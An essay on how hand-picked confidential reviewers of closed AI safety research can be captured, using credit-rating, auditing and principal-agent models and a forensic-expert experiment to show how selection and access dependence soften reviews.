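# Capture of Hand-Picked Reviewers in AI Safety Research

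## What confidential review is and how reviewers can be captured

Confidential review is criticism by outsiders who see unpublished material and must keep it secret. Suppose twenty people work together on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. They have spent two years on a research agenda, a plan that sets out which problems to work on, which methods to use, and why the work should reduce risk. They have published almost none of it. Before committing the next three years, the group's director picks three outside researchers, has them sign a non-disclosure agreement, and sends each an eighty-page document. She pays each a few thousand dollars for a frank written critique. One used to share an office with her, another hopes to run experiments on the group's private models next year, and the third has no tie to the group but agrees with it on almost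 everything. Six weeks later, all three have written favourable reviews, and the director tells the group's donors so.

When a group hand-picks its reviewers, they may be captured, which means that their judgement comes to serve the group instead of the people who rely on the review, such as donors. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A favourable review may reflect capture, but the agenda may also simply be good, so donors have to decide how much weight to give the review.

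### Why closed groups want critics

A closed group withholds some or all of its work from the public, usually because the work could be misused or has commercial value. Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, gives both reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Malicious actors could use some of its safety-relevant information, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training.

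A nonprofit with nothing to sell can also worry about misuse of its research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on how to aim AI systems at chosen goals, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal by default. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explains the policy partly by the fear that a better theory of how to aim AI systems would also help others build more powerful ones. Some of the other reasons had little to do with danger. Writing up half-formed ideas takes time, and MIRI's researchers reported thinking more freely when everyone knew that their discussions would stay private.

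A group that keeps its research secret loses outside critics. MIRI's own list of drawbacks included getting less scientific feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and leaving donors less able to tell whether the work deserved support. It expected to face both problems more or less in full. Conjecture, an AI safety company, weighed a similar trade-off when it wrote its internal policy on hazardous information. Each extra person who knows something could spread it, but without sharing, nobody can check that people are doing useful work.

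Confidential review is meant to recover both the feedback and the outside trust that are lost when research is kept private, but these two aims conflict. A director who only wants to find the mistakes in her agenda has good reason to want a harsh reviewer, but if she also plans to show the review to a donor, a board or a regulator, she has a reason to want a lenient one.

### A small pool of qualified strangers

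Even a director who wanted reviewers they didn't know would have few to choose from. A useful critic has to know the current methods, the arguments about how AI could go wrong, and often much about how the leading companies operate. People mostly learn these things by working alongside those they might later review. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with the leading companies' own staff. It cites a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, that shared social circles and "similar schools of thought" could leave the field with an ideological monoculture.

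The ties are personal as well as professional. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Much of the field's money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. The best known, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, and found the same names recurring across their boards and staff.

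None of this shows that any particular review was lenient. One reader made that objection in a reply to *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI. The reader argued that expertise is rare, that financial regulators also hire from the industry they police, and that it is better to criticise specific decisions than to infer harm from who knows whom. That seems right about individual reviewers, but if nearly everyone in the field has some tie, a donor cannot fix the problem by insisting on a reviewer who has none. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* about embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They think excluding everyone with an earlier connection to a leading developer would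 be impractical and undesirable.

### Selection and dependence

A reviewer can be fully captured before opening the document. If the director picks readers who are friendly or share her assumptions, they can write exactly what they believe and still miss what a stranger would have caught. This can happen without the director intending it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to deal with people already known than to check strangers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Picking three like-minded readers instead of one helps less than it seems to, because people who share an assumption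 tend to miss the same flaw.

Selection can also be deliberate. In reviewer shopping, a group sounds out several reviewers and uses or publishes only the favourable reviews, so the donors never hear of the others. A group can also choose when to be reviewed. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results.

Dependence acts later, and on people who may have started out quite critical. The reviewer sees the flaw but could lose a fee, a friendship, a job or access by writing it down. Writers on AI evaluation often discuss access dependence, a reviewer's need for the group's continued permission to see its models, data, staff or documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an implicit pressure on outside assessors to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. A job offer can create similar pressure.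 Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) opens with an invented evaluator whose sister works at the company he is evaluating. Halfway through the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that he will lose both the job and the next invitation if his result is anything short of glowing.

There is less testimony than argument on this point. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* reports that insiders said they could not criticise AI companies in public without losing access to their models. The insiders are unnamed and the author wants evaluators to lose their funding, so the claim needs corroboration. Reviewers also differ a good deal in how much they depend on developers. In a reply to a commenter on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an online post from a member of the safety group Redwood Research, Buck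 said that Redwood relies little on official relationships with AI developers and that losing them would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence.

If the group could never learn who wrote which review, a reviewer who hopes for access next year would probably write a harsher one, while a like-minded reviewer would write the same review. Anonymity might therefore weaken dependence, but it would do nothing about selection. The two routes also merge over several rounds, because a director who stops inviting her harsher reviewers ends up with the mild ones.

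### What softening looks like

Softening means making a critique milder than the reviewer's evidence warrants. Suppose the director's agenda rests on a detector for deceptive AI models, and the group trains this detector on models that it has deliberately taught to deceive. An appendix reports a single test on models that picked up deception by themselves. A reviewer who held nothing back might write:

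> The plan assumes that the detector will also catch models that learn to deceive on their own. In the group's only test of this, the detector missed 31 of 40. Unless the detector improves, the second and third years of the plan will not reduce risk. This problem is critical, and the group should stop this part of the work until the detector passes.

The same reviewer, hoping for another invitation, might send this instead:

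> The detector performs well on the models the group trained for the purpose. Testing it on a wider range of models would be an interesting direction for future work. Severity: moderate.

Only the severity rating in the second version is false. The reviewer has also left out the 31 misses, narrowed the scope to the models on which the detector works, and turned a demand to stop into a suggestion. The donors cannot notice these changes because the appendix is confidential. The director can notice them, but she has little reason to complain.

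The reviewer may never have drafted the harsh version. Kalkar and colleagues point out that bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present results, even without conscious intent. A reviewer who likes the group might skim the appendix, or see 31 misses as an early result that more training will improve.

### Who holds the four powers

Any review arrangement involves four powers, which are selecting the reviewers, paying them, controlling their access and controlling publication. In the story, the director holds all four. By choosing the reviewers, she determines what they are likely to believe before they start. They have reasons to please her because she pays them and grants their access, and by controlling access she also limits what they can discover (she could have left out the appendix). And she decides whether anyone else hears what they found. According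 to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading AI companies have similar powers, largely deciding what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, made a similar list for outside scrutiny of large language models. They treated selection and pay as one item and added scope, since a developer who sets the questions can exclude the important ones. They also argued that whoever grants access can in effect veto any scrutiny.

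Legitimate and illegitimate reasons for secrecy are hardest to separate at publication. Many contracts provide for publication review, which lets the reviewed group read a review before release and redact it or, in some contracts, block it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. That concern may well be sincere, but the figure of 31 misses out of 40 could be both a trade secret and the most damaging fact in the review. A reader who sees a redacted line cannot tell whether the group was protecting a trade secret or hiding a damaging result.

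If the group loses one of its powers, it still has the others. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks for full editorial control and for no payment that depends on the findings. An evaluator with both still needs to be given access for the next evaluation. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams with authority over the design, but not over the computing, data, funding and model access, never reached more than partial independence. Their definition of independence includes being able to continue without a provider's approval, so the result is partly true by definition and works better as an illustration than as proof.

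### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance, and the distinction is useful here too. TXCPA's *A Refresher on Auditor Independence* (2026), written for Texas accountants, defines independence in fact as the auditor's objectivity and impartiality while doing the work. Independence in appearance means avoiding situations that a reasonable third party who knew all the relevant facts would see as impairing that objectivity. *Chapter 3* of an older edition of the US government's auditing standards tells auditors to decline work, with some exceptions, even if their independence could merely appear impaired to others. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Independence* (2024), from the regulator of US company audits, calls both kinds of independence fundamental to investor confidence.

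A reviewer can be independent without looking it, and the reverse. The director's old office-mate does not look independent, but might be the one person willing to tell her that the plan is bad. A like-minded reviewer who has no friends in the group and does not want access passes most tests of appearance, but may be the least able to see the flaw. Outsiders can check only appearance, and in a confidential review they often cannot check even that, because the test assumes an observer who knows the relevant facts and the donors may not know who the reviewers were. Applying the auditors' rule of declining whenever a tie looks bad would also disqualify a large part of the pool.

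### Reading a mild review

A mild review may result from capture or from good work, and its text rarely settles which. In an invented example, donors start out thinking the agenda is equally likely to be sound or flawed. An independent reviewer writes a mild review of a sound agenda 80% of the time and of a flawed one 20% of the time. For a captured reviewer, the figures are 95% and 80%. A mild review then raises the chance that the agenda is sound from 50% to 80% if the donors know the reviewer is independent, but only to 54% if they know the reviewer is captured. If they think there is a 30% chance of capture, a mild review should raise their estimate that the agenda is sound to 69% and their estimate that the reviewer is captured to 43%. A severe review is easier to interpret because, with these numbers, it raises the chance that the agenda is flawed to 80% whether or not the reviewer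 is captured.

Replacing invented numbers with real ones would require knowing how good the work was, what the reviewer concluded, and what the same reviewer would have concluded with nothing at stake. The public seldom learns even the conclusion of a confidential review of AI safety work. Charnock and colleagues describe one possible arrangement in which the public never learns that a review took place. A published conclusion may rest on facts that readers cannot see, which Buck calls "evidence-laundering" (without meaning it as an insult). Groups have the least reason to release harsh reviews. Nobody may know for years whether a research agenda reduced risk, so there is often no outcome to compare a review with.

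Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from elsewhere. Economists have formally modeled how people choose and depend on a reviewer. Laboratory experimenters can know the right answer and vary only the reviewer's incentives. Field trials and rule changes have altered who picks or pays real inspectors. Journals, audit firms and credit rating agencies have long records, sometimes with a later bankruptcy or default that shows who was right. Case reports, including those on the evaluation nonprofit METR's reviews at AI companies, come closest to the situation of the director's three reviewers, but they are few and lack a comparison group.

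## Economic models of choosing and depending on a reviewer

Economists have mostly modeled selection and dependence separately. Their models show how biased a verdict would be if everyone behaved in a stated way, including if everyone were honest, but not how often reviewers actually soften their verdicts. Most of the models describe credit raters, auditors, employees or political advisers, so each applies to a secret research agenda only as far as its assumptions hold there.

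### Honest raters, inflated ratings

A company that wants to sell a bond usually needs a credit rating, which is an agency's opinion of how likely the bond is to default. Suppose several agencies each give the company an honest estimate that is right on average, and the company publishes only the most favourable one. The published rating will be too high on average, even though every agency was honest.

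In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp used a model of issuers shopping for ratings to explain why ratings had become inflated in the years before the financial crisis. Issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain why the bias appeared when it did. They attributed the bias to assets becoming more complex. Honest agencies give a simple bond much the same rating, so an issuer gains little by approaching several of them. They disagree more about a complicated product, so the best rating an issuer can find may be much better than the typical one.

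The same thing can happen to the director's agenda. Suppose honest reviewers' scores follow a bell curve centered on the agenda's true quality, with a standard deviation of 1. A single score is right on average. If the director gets scores from three reviewers whose errors are independent and shows her donors only the highest, that score will be 0.85 too high on average. With five reviewers, it will be 1.16 too high on average. The chance that the score she shows overrates the agenda by at least one standard deviation is 16% with one reviewer, 40% with the best of three, and 58% with the best of five.

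The bias grows in proportion to how much honest reviewers disagree. On a ten-point scale, the highest of three scores is about 0.4 points too high if the standard deviation is half a point, and about 1.7 points too high if it is two points. Research agendas in AI safety are probably closer to the second case, since competent people disagree about whether whole lines of work reduce risk at all.

Donors who know that the director asked three people can subtract 0.85. After that correction, the best of three reviews is a better guide than a single review, because its error has a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 1. The average of all three would be better still, at 0.58. The harm comes from not knowing how many people she asked. Donors who assume that she asked two will subtract 0.56, and if she really asked five, they will still overrate the agenda by 0.60. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model,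 issuers profit from investors who make no correction. That assumption seems harsh for professional investors, but it fits confidential review fairly well, since a non-disclosure agreement can stop the unused reviewers from revealing that they wrote a review.

### Five reviewers who count as one and a half

If the director published every review, she could no longer shop, but her reviewers might still all make the same mistake. Let n reviewers have errors of the same size, and let the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their scores is then as accurate as the average of

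n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Each error has a shared part and a private part. Averaging over more people shrinks the private part and leaves the shared part untouched.

Five reviewers with ρ = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent reviewers. Adding more such reviewers hardly helps, since fifty count as 1.6 and no number of them can count as more than 1.7. Two strangers with unrelated errors would count as 2, more than all fifty. Replacing one of the original five with such a stranger would raise the panel from 1.5 to 2.4, if the donors gave the stranger's score the extra weight it warrants.

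The value of 0.6 is illustrative. The formula also understates the error of hand-picked panels, because it assumes that the shared error is as likely to hurt the agenda as to help it. If the director picks people who accept her premises, the shared error will tend to favour her agenda. If it does so by half a standard deviation, the average of fifty reviews will be that much too high, and donors who see fifty people agree may become very confident in it.

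Like-minded reviewers leave less room for shopping because their scores differ less. At ρ = 0.6, the highest of five scores is 0.74 too high instead of 1.16. A director with enough like-minded friends also has less need to shop.

### When softening pays

Dependence needs a different kind of model, in which the reviewer has seen the flaw and decides whether to report it. Leaving conscience aside for the moment, a reviewer gains by softening when

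(added chance of losing access) × (value of access) > (chance of exposure) × (loss of reputation).

The added chance is how much higher the chance is with a harsh review than with a mild one. Exposure means that people whose opinion the reviewer cares about learn that she had evidence for a harsher verdict than she gave.

Suppose the reviewer hopes to run experiments on the group's private models next year, and that access is worth $50,000 to her. The group has a 10% chance of turning her down after a mild review and a 40% chance after a harsh one. The extra 30 percentage points give the harsh review an expected cost of $15,000. If she softened the review and someone exposed her, she would lose $100,000 in future work and standing. When the appendix is public, she puts the chance that somebody notices the 31 misses at 25%, so softening has an expected cost of $25,000 and she writes the harsh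 review. When the appendix is confidential, the chance is only 5% and the expected cost is $5,000, so she softens it. She would write the harsh review if the chance of exposure were above 15%, so back-checking one review in five would be enough if the checks always caught softening.

Secrecy can also reduce the left side of the inequality. A harsh review does the group less damage if nobody outside it will read the review, so the director has less reason to punish the reviewer. If confidentiality cut the added chance of losing access from 30 percentage points to 8, harshness would cost the reviewer only $4,000, and he would report the flaw even with a 5% chance of exposure. This is an argument for keeping some reviews entirely private. But the director passes the verdict to her donors and keeps the evidence to herself, so a harsh verdict can cost the group money while a soft one is still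 hard to expose.

The inequality leaves out the reputation for finding flaws that a public critic gains by finding a serious one. A confidential critic mostly doesn't gain this reputation, which is another reason to expect milder confidential reviews. But the inequality also leaves out many people's dislike of misleading others. In the confidential case, the reviewer stays honest if she would give up more than $10,000 to avoid misleading others, and some researchers surely would. The inequality also doesn't cover softening that the reviewer is unaware of.

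### Credit raters with something to lose

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model dependence and shopping together. In their model, rating agencies can lie, issuers can buy only the ratings they like, and some investors take ratings at face value. Their 2010 working paper gives the steps in detail. An agency posts its fee, receives a private and imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it chooses to publish the rating. It never buys a bad one, because that would lower the price of what it is selling. An agency with a bad signal can therefore be honest and earn nothing, or lie and collect the fee. If the investment later defaults, investors find out about the lie and ignore the agency from then on.

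The agency lies when the fee is larger than the expected loss of reputation. Suppose a bad signal is right 80% of the time and a bad investment defaults half the time, so a lie leads to default 40% of the time. If a default would cost the agency $100,000 in future profits, it will lie for any fee above $40,000.

Trusting investors pay more for anything with a good rating, so the issuer can afford a higher fee and the rating agency is more tempted to lie. Sophisticated investors see through an inflated rating. Bolton and colleagues conclude that ratings inflation should be worst in boom times, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. They also find that an agency is more prone to inflate ratings for a large or repeat client, and a reviewer who hopes for another invitation has much the same incentive.

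Under the model's assumptions, two honest agencies leave the market worse off than one honest agency, though still better off than one agency that lies. Investors could in principle learn more from two agencies, but the issuer gets two chances at a good rating and can drop the bad one. Forcing the issuer to buy both ratings solves this problem. So a second reviewer helps the donors when they see both reviews, but may do harm when the director chooses which one to show.

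In a two-period version of the model, reputation is only the profit that the agency can still earn later. The agency always lies in the last period because it has nothing left to protect. In the first period, with the same 40% as before, it tells the truth only if the future matters to it more than 2.5 times as much as the present. A researcher who does one review and then returns to her own work is already in her last period as a reviewer. Her reputation as a researcher may restrain her, but only if somebody connects her with the review.

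The model makes reputation a stronger check on lying by assuming that, after a default, investors can tell for certain whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. Its authors call this assumption somewhat extreme. Research agendas rarely reach a point that reveals whether a reviewer lied, and they can fail for reasons no reviewer could have foreseen. If bad outcomes exposed a lie only one time in ten, the 40% would fall to 4%, and the reviewer's future standing would have to be worth 25 times what she gains by softening her review.

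Bolton and colleagues use the model to test reforms. If issuers have to pay in advance, whatever the rating turns out to be, agencies no longer have a reason to inflate ratings. Issuers can still shop for the best rating, so they would also make agencies disclose every rating that an issuer has paid for. With both rules, the market does as well as the agencies' information allows. But an agency that has already been paid has no reason to work hard, and they warn that it might choose the least accurate method available, so they add oversight of methods. An advance fee would also leave a confidential reviewer dependent on being given access again the next year.

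One part of the model applies poorly to AI safety research. After a bad rating, the issuer can repackage the investment so that its safest slice barely earns a good one. In the model, this is pure waste, because the repackaging only deceives trusting investors. A research group that rewrites its agenda after a bad review may have fixed the problem, which is a main purpose of the review. Or it may have narrowed the agenda to the AI models on which the detector works and asked the reviewer to look again. Donors who see only the final approval cannot tell which happened.

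### Reviewers with many clients

The best-known argument that dependence need not make a reviewer lenient comes from auditing. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), Linda DeAngelo notes that an auditor who already knows a company's books can check them more cheaply than a newcomer. The auditor therefore profits from keeping each client, which gives the client some power over the auditor. But an auditor caught cheating for one client may also lose the profits from the others, so auditors with more clients have more to lose and should be harder to sway.

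The number of clients can greatly affect whether an auditor stays honest. Suppose all clients are worth the same, a harsh report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing the client it concerns, and an auditor caught softening a report loses every other client. An auditor with one client has no others to lose and always softens its report. With four clients, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to keep the auditor honest, and with twenty, the chance need only be 1.6%.

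These numbers hold only if the clients are of similar size. If one of the twenty brings in half the income, the deposit against cheating for that client is only as large as the income at risk, and the auditor stays honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 30%. AI safety reviewers are likely to depend this heavily on a single client, because only a few companies have the most advanced models.

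The argument also holds only if the other clients leave when they learn that the auditor cheated. Companies have a reason to leave if investors trust strict auditors more and offer better terms to the companies that hire them. A closed group whose donors cannot tell a strict reviewer from a lenient one has no such reason, and might prefer a reviewer who went easy on somebody else. A harsh review might also frighten off other clients, in which case a reviewer with many clients has more to lose from being honest as well as from cheating.

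A larger pool of reviewers would make their errors less correlated, but it might also weaken the incentive that keeps a reviewer with many clients honest. A good reputation is worth protecting because it lets an auditor charge more, and it does so only while rivals cannot easily acquire one. If many new reviewers could quickly become as trusted as the old ones, competition would remove that premium, and every reviewer would have less to lose from a damaged reputation.

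### Side deals between reviewer and reviewed

In DeAngelo's argument the client puts pressure on the auditor. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models cooperation between the supervisor and the supervised against the person they both work for. An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about how productive the worker could be, and can show or hide it but cannot forge it. If hiding the evidence benefits the worker, the two can share the gain. The worker can reward the supervisor with money, a favour or continued friendship.

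To prevent this, the owner has to reward the supervisor for revealing the evidence by at least as much as the worker could offer for hiding it. Suppose reporting the 31 misses would cost the director's group $400,000 in donations, and a favour from the group is worth a quarter as much to the reviewer as it costs the group. The group could offer the reviewer favours worth up to $100,000 to her for keeping quiet, so the donors would have to promise her at least that much for speaking up, which is far more than a fee of a few thousand dollars.

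The assumption about evidence fits the detector test well, since a reviewer can leave out the 31 misses but can hardly invent them. The assumption about who sets the terms does not fit, because the owner in Tirole's model writes the supervisor's contract, whereas the director's donors have no contract with her reviewers and cannot counter anything she offers. She does not even need to make an offer if the reviewers already know what would please her.

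A supervisor can also help the worker by not monitoring at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to deals in which the worker pays the supervisor beforehand to stop monitoring. They find that the owner can ignore such deals when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. That condition probably doesn't hold for the donors, because reading eighty pages closely enough to notice what an appendix implies is slow and may turn up nothing. Skimming also leaves even less evidence than hiding a result.

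### Paying people to agree

A reviewer can be pulled towards the director's view even when the director wants the truth. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that cannot measure a worker's output directly and has to rely on a supervisor's judgement. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism with the example of a boss who wants to estimate some number and has a rough guess. An employee can work to produce a better estimate, but if nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only judge that estimate by how close it is to her own. The employee then does well by finding out what the boss thinks.

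How far this distorts the report depends on how much the employee knows about the boss's view. An employee who knows nothing about it does best to report his honest estimate, since that is also his best guess at what she believes. Suppose instead that he has heard a hint of her opinion, and that his own reading, her opinion and the hint each contain an independent error of the same size. To come as close as possible to her opinion, he should give the hint two-thirds of the weight and his own reading one-third. To come as close as possible to the truth, he should reverse those weights. An employee who knows her opinion exactly will repeat it, and she will learn nothing from his report.

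Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. For reviewers, this would mean a flat fee, with no bonus for reviews that the director found insightful. Workers then make less effort, but Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a suitably designed contract can get a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Yes-men are therefore avoidable in principle. The result helps a donor less, because the person who designs the contract has to want an honest answer, and a director who also needs a favourable review to show others may not.

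Making several reviewers compete may not prevent capture. Cummins and Nyman (2013) study a contest in which employees gather private information before making investment decisions, and the firm rewards them by rank. The contest can itself push employees towards decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions. Paying each employee under a separate contract reduces this effect. A director who plans to invite back only the most impressive of her three reviewers has set up a similar contest.

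*Why Yes Men* also points out that in Prendergast's model, a boss who wants effort should hide her opinion until the last moment, yet real bosses with yes-men tend to make their opinions known. The post suggests that this is because bosses have their own bosses, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. This explanation fits confidential review closely. The director cannot hide her opinion because her eighty pages state it, and her donors will think better of her if three outsiders share it.

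### What a friend's rejection is worth

There is also a respectable case for friendly reviewers. Randall Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) considers a politician who must choose between two options with the help of imperfect advisers. Calvert shows that a politician who already leans towards one option can do better with an adviser biased in the same direction. If that adviser recommends against the option, the advice is surprising, and it may be the only advice strong enough to change the decision.

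By Bayes' rule, the odds that an agenda is sound after a verdict equal the prior odds multiplied by how much likelier that verdict is for a sound agenda than for a flawed one. Suppose a friend of the group approves 95% of sound agendas and 70% of flawed ones. If the prior chance that the agenda is sound is 50%, the friend's approval raises it to only 95/(95 + 70), or 58%, while a rejection lowers it to 5/(5 + 30), or 14%. The table compares the friend with a neutral reviewer and a hostile one. The neutral reviewer approves 80% of sound agendas and 20% of flawed ones, like the independent reviewer in the earlier example. The hostile reviewer reverses the friend's bias, approving 30% of sound agendas and 5% of flawed ones. The table also gives results for readers who start out sceptical or convinced.

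| Chance beforehand that the agenda is sound | Friend approves / rejects | Neutral reviewer approves / rejects | Hostile reviewer approves / rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% / 7% | 63% / 10% | 72% / 24% |
| 50% | 58% / 14% | 80% / 20% | 86% / 42% |
| 80% | 84% / 40% | 94% / 50% | 96% / 75% |

Suppose the director is 80% sure of her agenda and would drop it only if her confidence fell below 45%. A rejection from the neutral reviewer lowers her confidence to 50%, so she carries on, as she would have without the review. A rejection from her friend lowers it to 40%, and she stops. For her own decision about the agenda, her friend is therefore the most useful of the three reviewers in the table.

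Her donors may need the hostile reviewer instead. A donor who starts at 30% and will fund the agenda only above 70% would not be persuaded by approval from the friend, which raises the chance to 37%, or from the neutral reviewer, which raises it to 63%. Only the hostile reviewer's approval would be enough. Calvert's argument applies equally to the director and the donor, but they need opposite reviewers because they lean in opposite directions. A director who commissions one review for her own use and then shows it to sceptical donors has probably chosen the wrong reviewer for one of the two purposes.

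The friend also misses most flawed agendas. If 50 out of 100 agendas are flawed, the friend rejects 15 of those 50 and the neutral reviewer rejects 40. The neutral reviewer also wrongly rejects 10 sound agendas, while the friend wrongly rejects only two or three. In this case, anyone who cares more about stopping bad work than about sparing good work should prefer the neutral reviewer.

Calvert's case depends on the friend being free to say no and the listener knowing the friend's bias. If access dependence turned half of the friend's rejections into approvals, a rejection would still be as convincing as before. But the friend would catch only seven or eight flawed agendas in a hundred instead of 15, and an approval would raise the donors' confidence in an agenda from 50% to only 53%. The director can also easily mistake an old colleague for a neutral reader, and so put 80% confidence in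 an agenda when the friend's approval justifies only 58%.

### Advisers who disagree and critics paid to object

In Calvert's model the adviser gets information without effort, but in Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009) the adviser has to work for it. The adviser and the decision-maker want the same outcome but begin with different opinions about how to reach it. An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker's plan works harder to find evidence because he expects it to prove the decision-maker wrong, while one who already agrees expects the decision-maker to choose well without more evidence and has little reason to look for it.

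The drawback of disagreement is that the reviewer may hide evidence for the other side. As an invented example, a like-minded reviewer might find decisive evidence 30% of the time and always report it. A reviewer who disagrees somewhat might find it 60% of the time and hide a quarter of it, so the director hears about it 45% of the time. A fierce opponent might find it 70% of the time and hide half, so the director hears about it 35% of the time. This pattern matches Che and Kartik's result, in which the best adviser disagrees to some extent. It is a good argument for inviting a sceptic who still cares whether AI goes well, and a weaker one for inviting somebody who thinks the whole field is a mistake.

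Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) goes further and considers paying people to take sides. It examines the case where investigators can be rewarded only according to the final decision. Suppose the group's board will cut the project if it sees only evidence against it, expand it if it sees only evidence in favour, and leave it unchanged if it sees both or neither. Searching for each kind of evidence costs $2,000 worth of effort and succeeds half the time. The board offers one neutral investigator $10,000 if the evidence changes its plans. Once he has found a serious flaw, he will not look for evidence in favour, because finding it would return the board to its original plan and lose him the bonus. The board cannot solve this by paying him when the plan stays the same, because he could earn that payment by doing nothing.

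With two investigators, the board can promise one $10,000 if it cuts the project and the other $10,000 if it expands the project. Each wins when his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected payment is therefore $2,500, more than the search costs, so both investigators search and the board gets the evidence on both sides. In a closed group, the director and her staff already argue for the agenda, and the group lacks only someone who gains if the board cuts it.

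Paid critics have an incentive to exaggerate. Che and Kartik, like Dewatripont and Tirole, limit this by assuming that advisers can hide evidence but cannot make it up. The assumption holds for parts of a research agenda. Anyone with the appendix can confirm that the detector missed 31 models out of 40, so the critic's motive for finding this hardly matters. But the assumption does not hold for a claim such as "this theory of how AI systems learn to deceive is probably wrong", which may be the most important thing a reviewer has to say. The board cannot verify that claim, so it has to consider the reviewer's motives. It will give the claim little weight if it comes from a paid opponent, but might stop the project if it comes from a friend who had every reason to approve.

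Confidentiality makes findings unverifiable to anyone who cannot see the evidence. The board can read the appendix but the donors cannot, so the donors have to take someone's word even for the 31 misses. The arguments for paid critics therefore work best inside the group, where people can check what the critic found, or with a third party whom both sides allow to see the evidence. Donors who have only a verdict must rely on the table, and to use it they need to know who wrote the review, which way that person leaned, and how many others the director asked.

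## Laboratory experiments on hired experts and appointed critics

Experimenters can test whether real experts favour whoever hires them by giving two groups of experts the same documents and randomly assigning who appears to have hired each expert. If the groups' verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the hiring caused the difference.

### The same files for both sides

US courts often ask psychologists how likely a sex offender is to offend again, and the psychologist usually works for either the prosecution or the defence. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' files and misled them about who wanted the scores. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts came from 15 states for free training in two scoring tools. Three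 weeks later they met for 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defence. According to the team's project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, he also hinted at more paid work. Everyone then scored the same offenders, and only four of the 108 guessed that the job was fake.

One of the tools, a psychopathy checklist, is scored out of 40 and requires judgements such as whether somebody is superficially charming. On the three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored the offender about three points higher than the defence's experts did. The largest difference in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a random prosecution expert will give a higher score than a random defence expert 73% of the time, instead of 50%. In 29% of all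 possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairings.

The other tool leaves less to judgement, and its scores differed less between the two sides. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a reposted blog summary, reports that the difference was statistically significant in only one of four cases. Assessing a research agenda is more like scoring the psychopathy checklist, and may leave even more to judgement, because nobody has a scoring manual for whether a plan to detect deceptive AI models will reduce risk.

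Many of the experts seem to have resisted favouring the side that hired them. For one offender, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34, so the two ranges largely overlapped. The researchers looked for traits that distinguished the experts who gave way, including experience and attitudes to sex offenders, but found none. Donors probably couldn't tell from CVs which reviewers would resist, either.

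None of the experts worked for a neutral party, so the three-point gap combines a pull towards the prosecution with a pull towards the defence. If the two are equally strong, each moved the scores by about 1.5 points. That smaller figure is the relevant one for the director's donors, who want to know how much her reviewers differ from neutral ones, not from her opponents.

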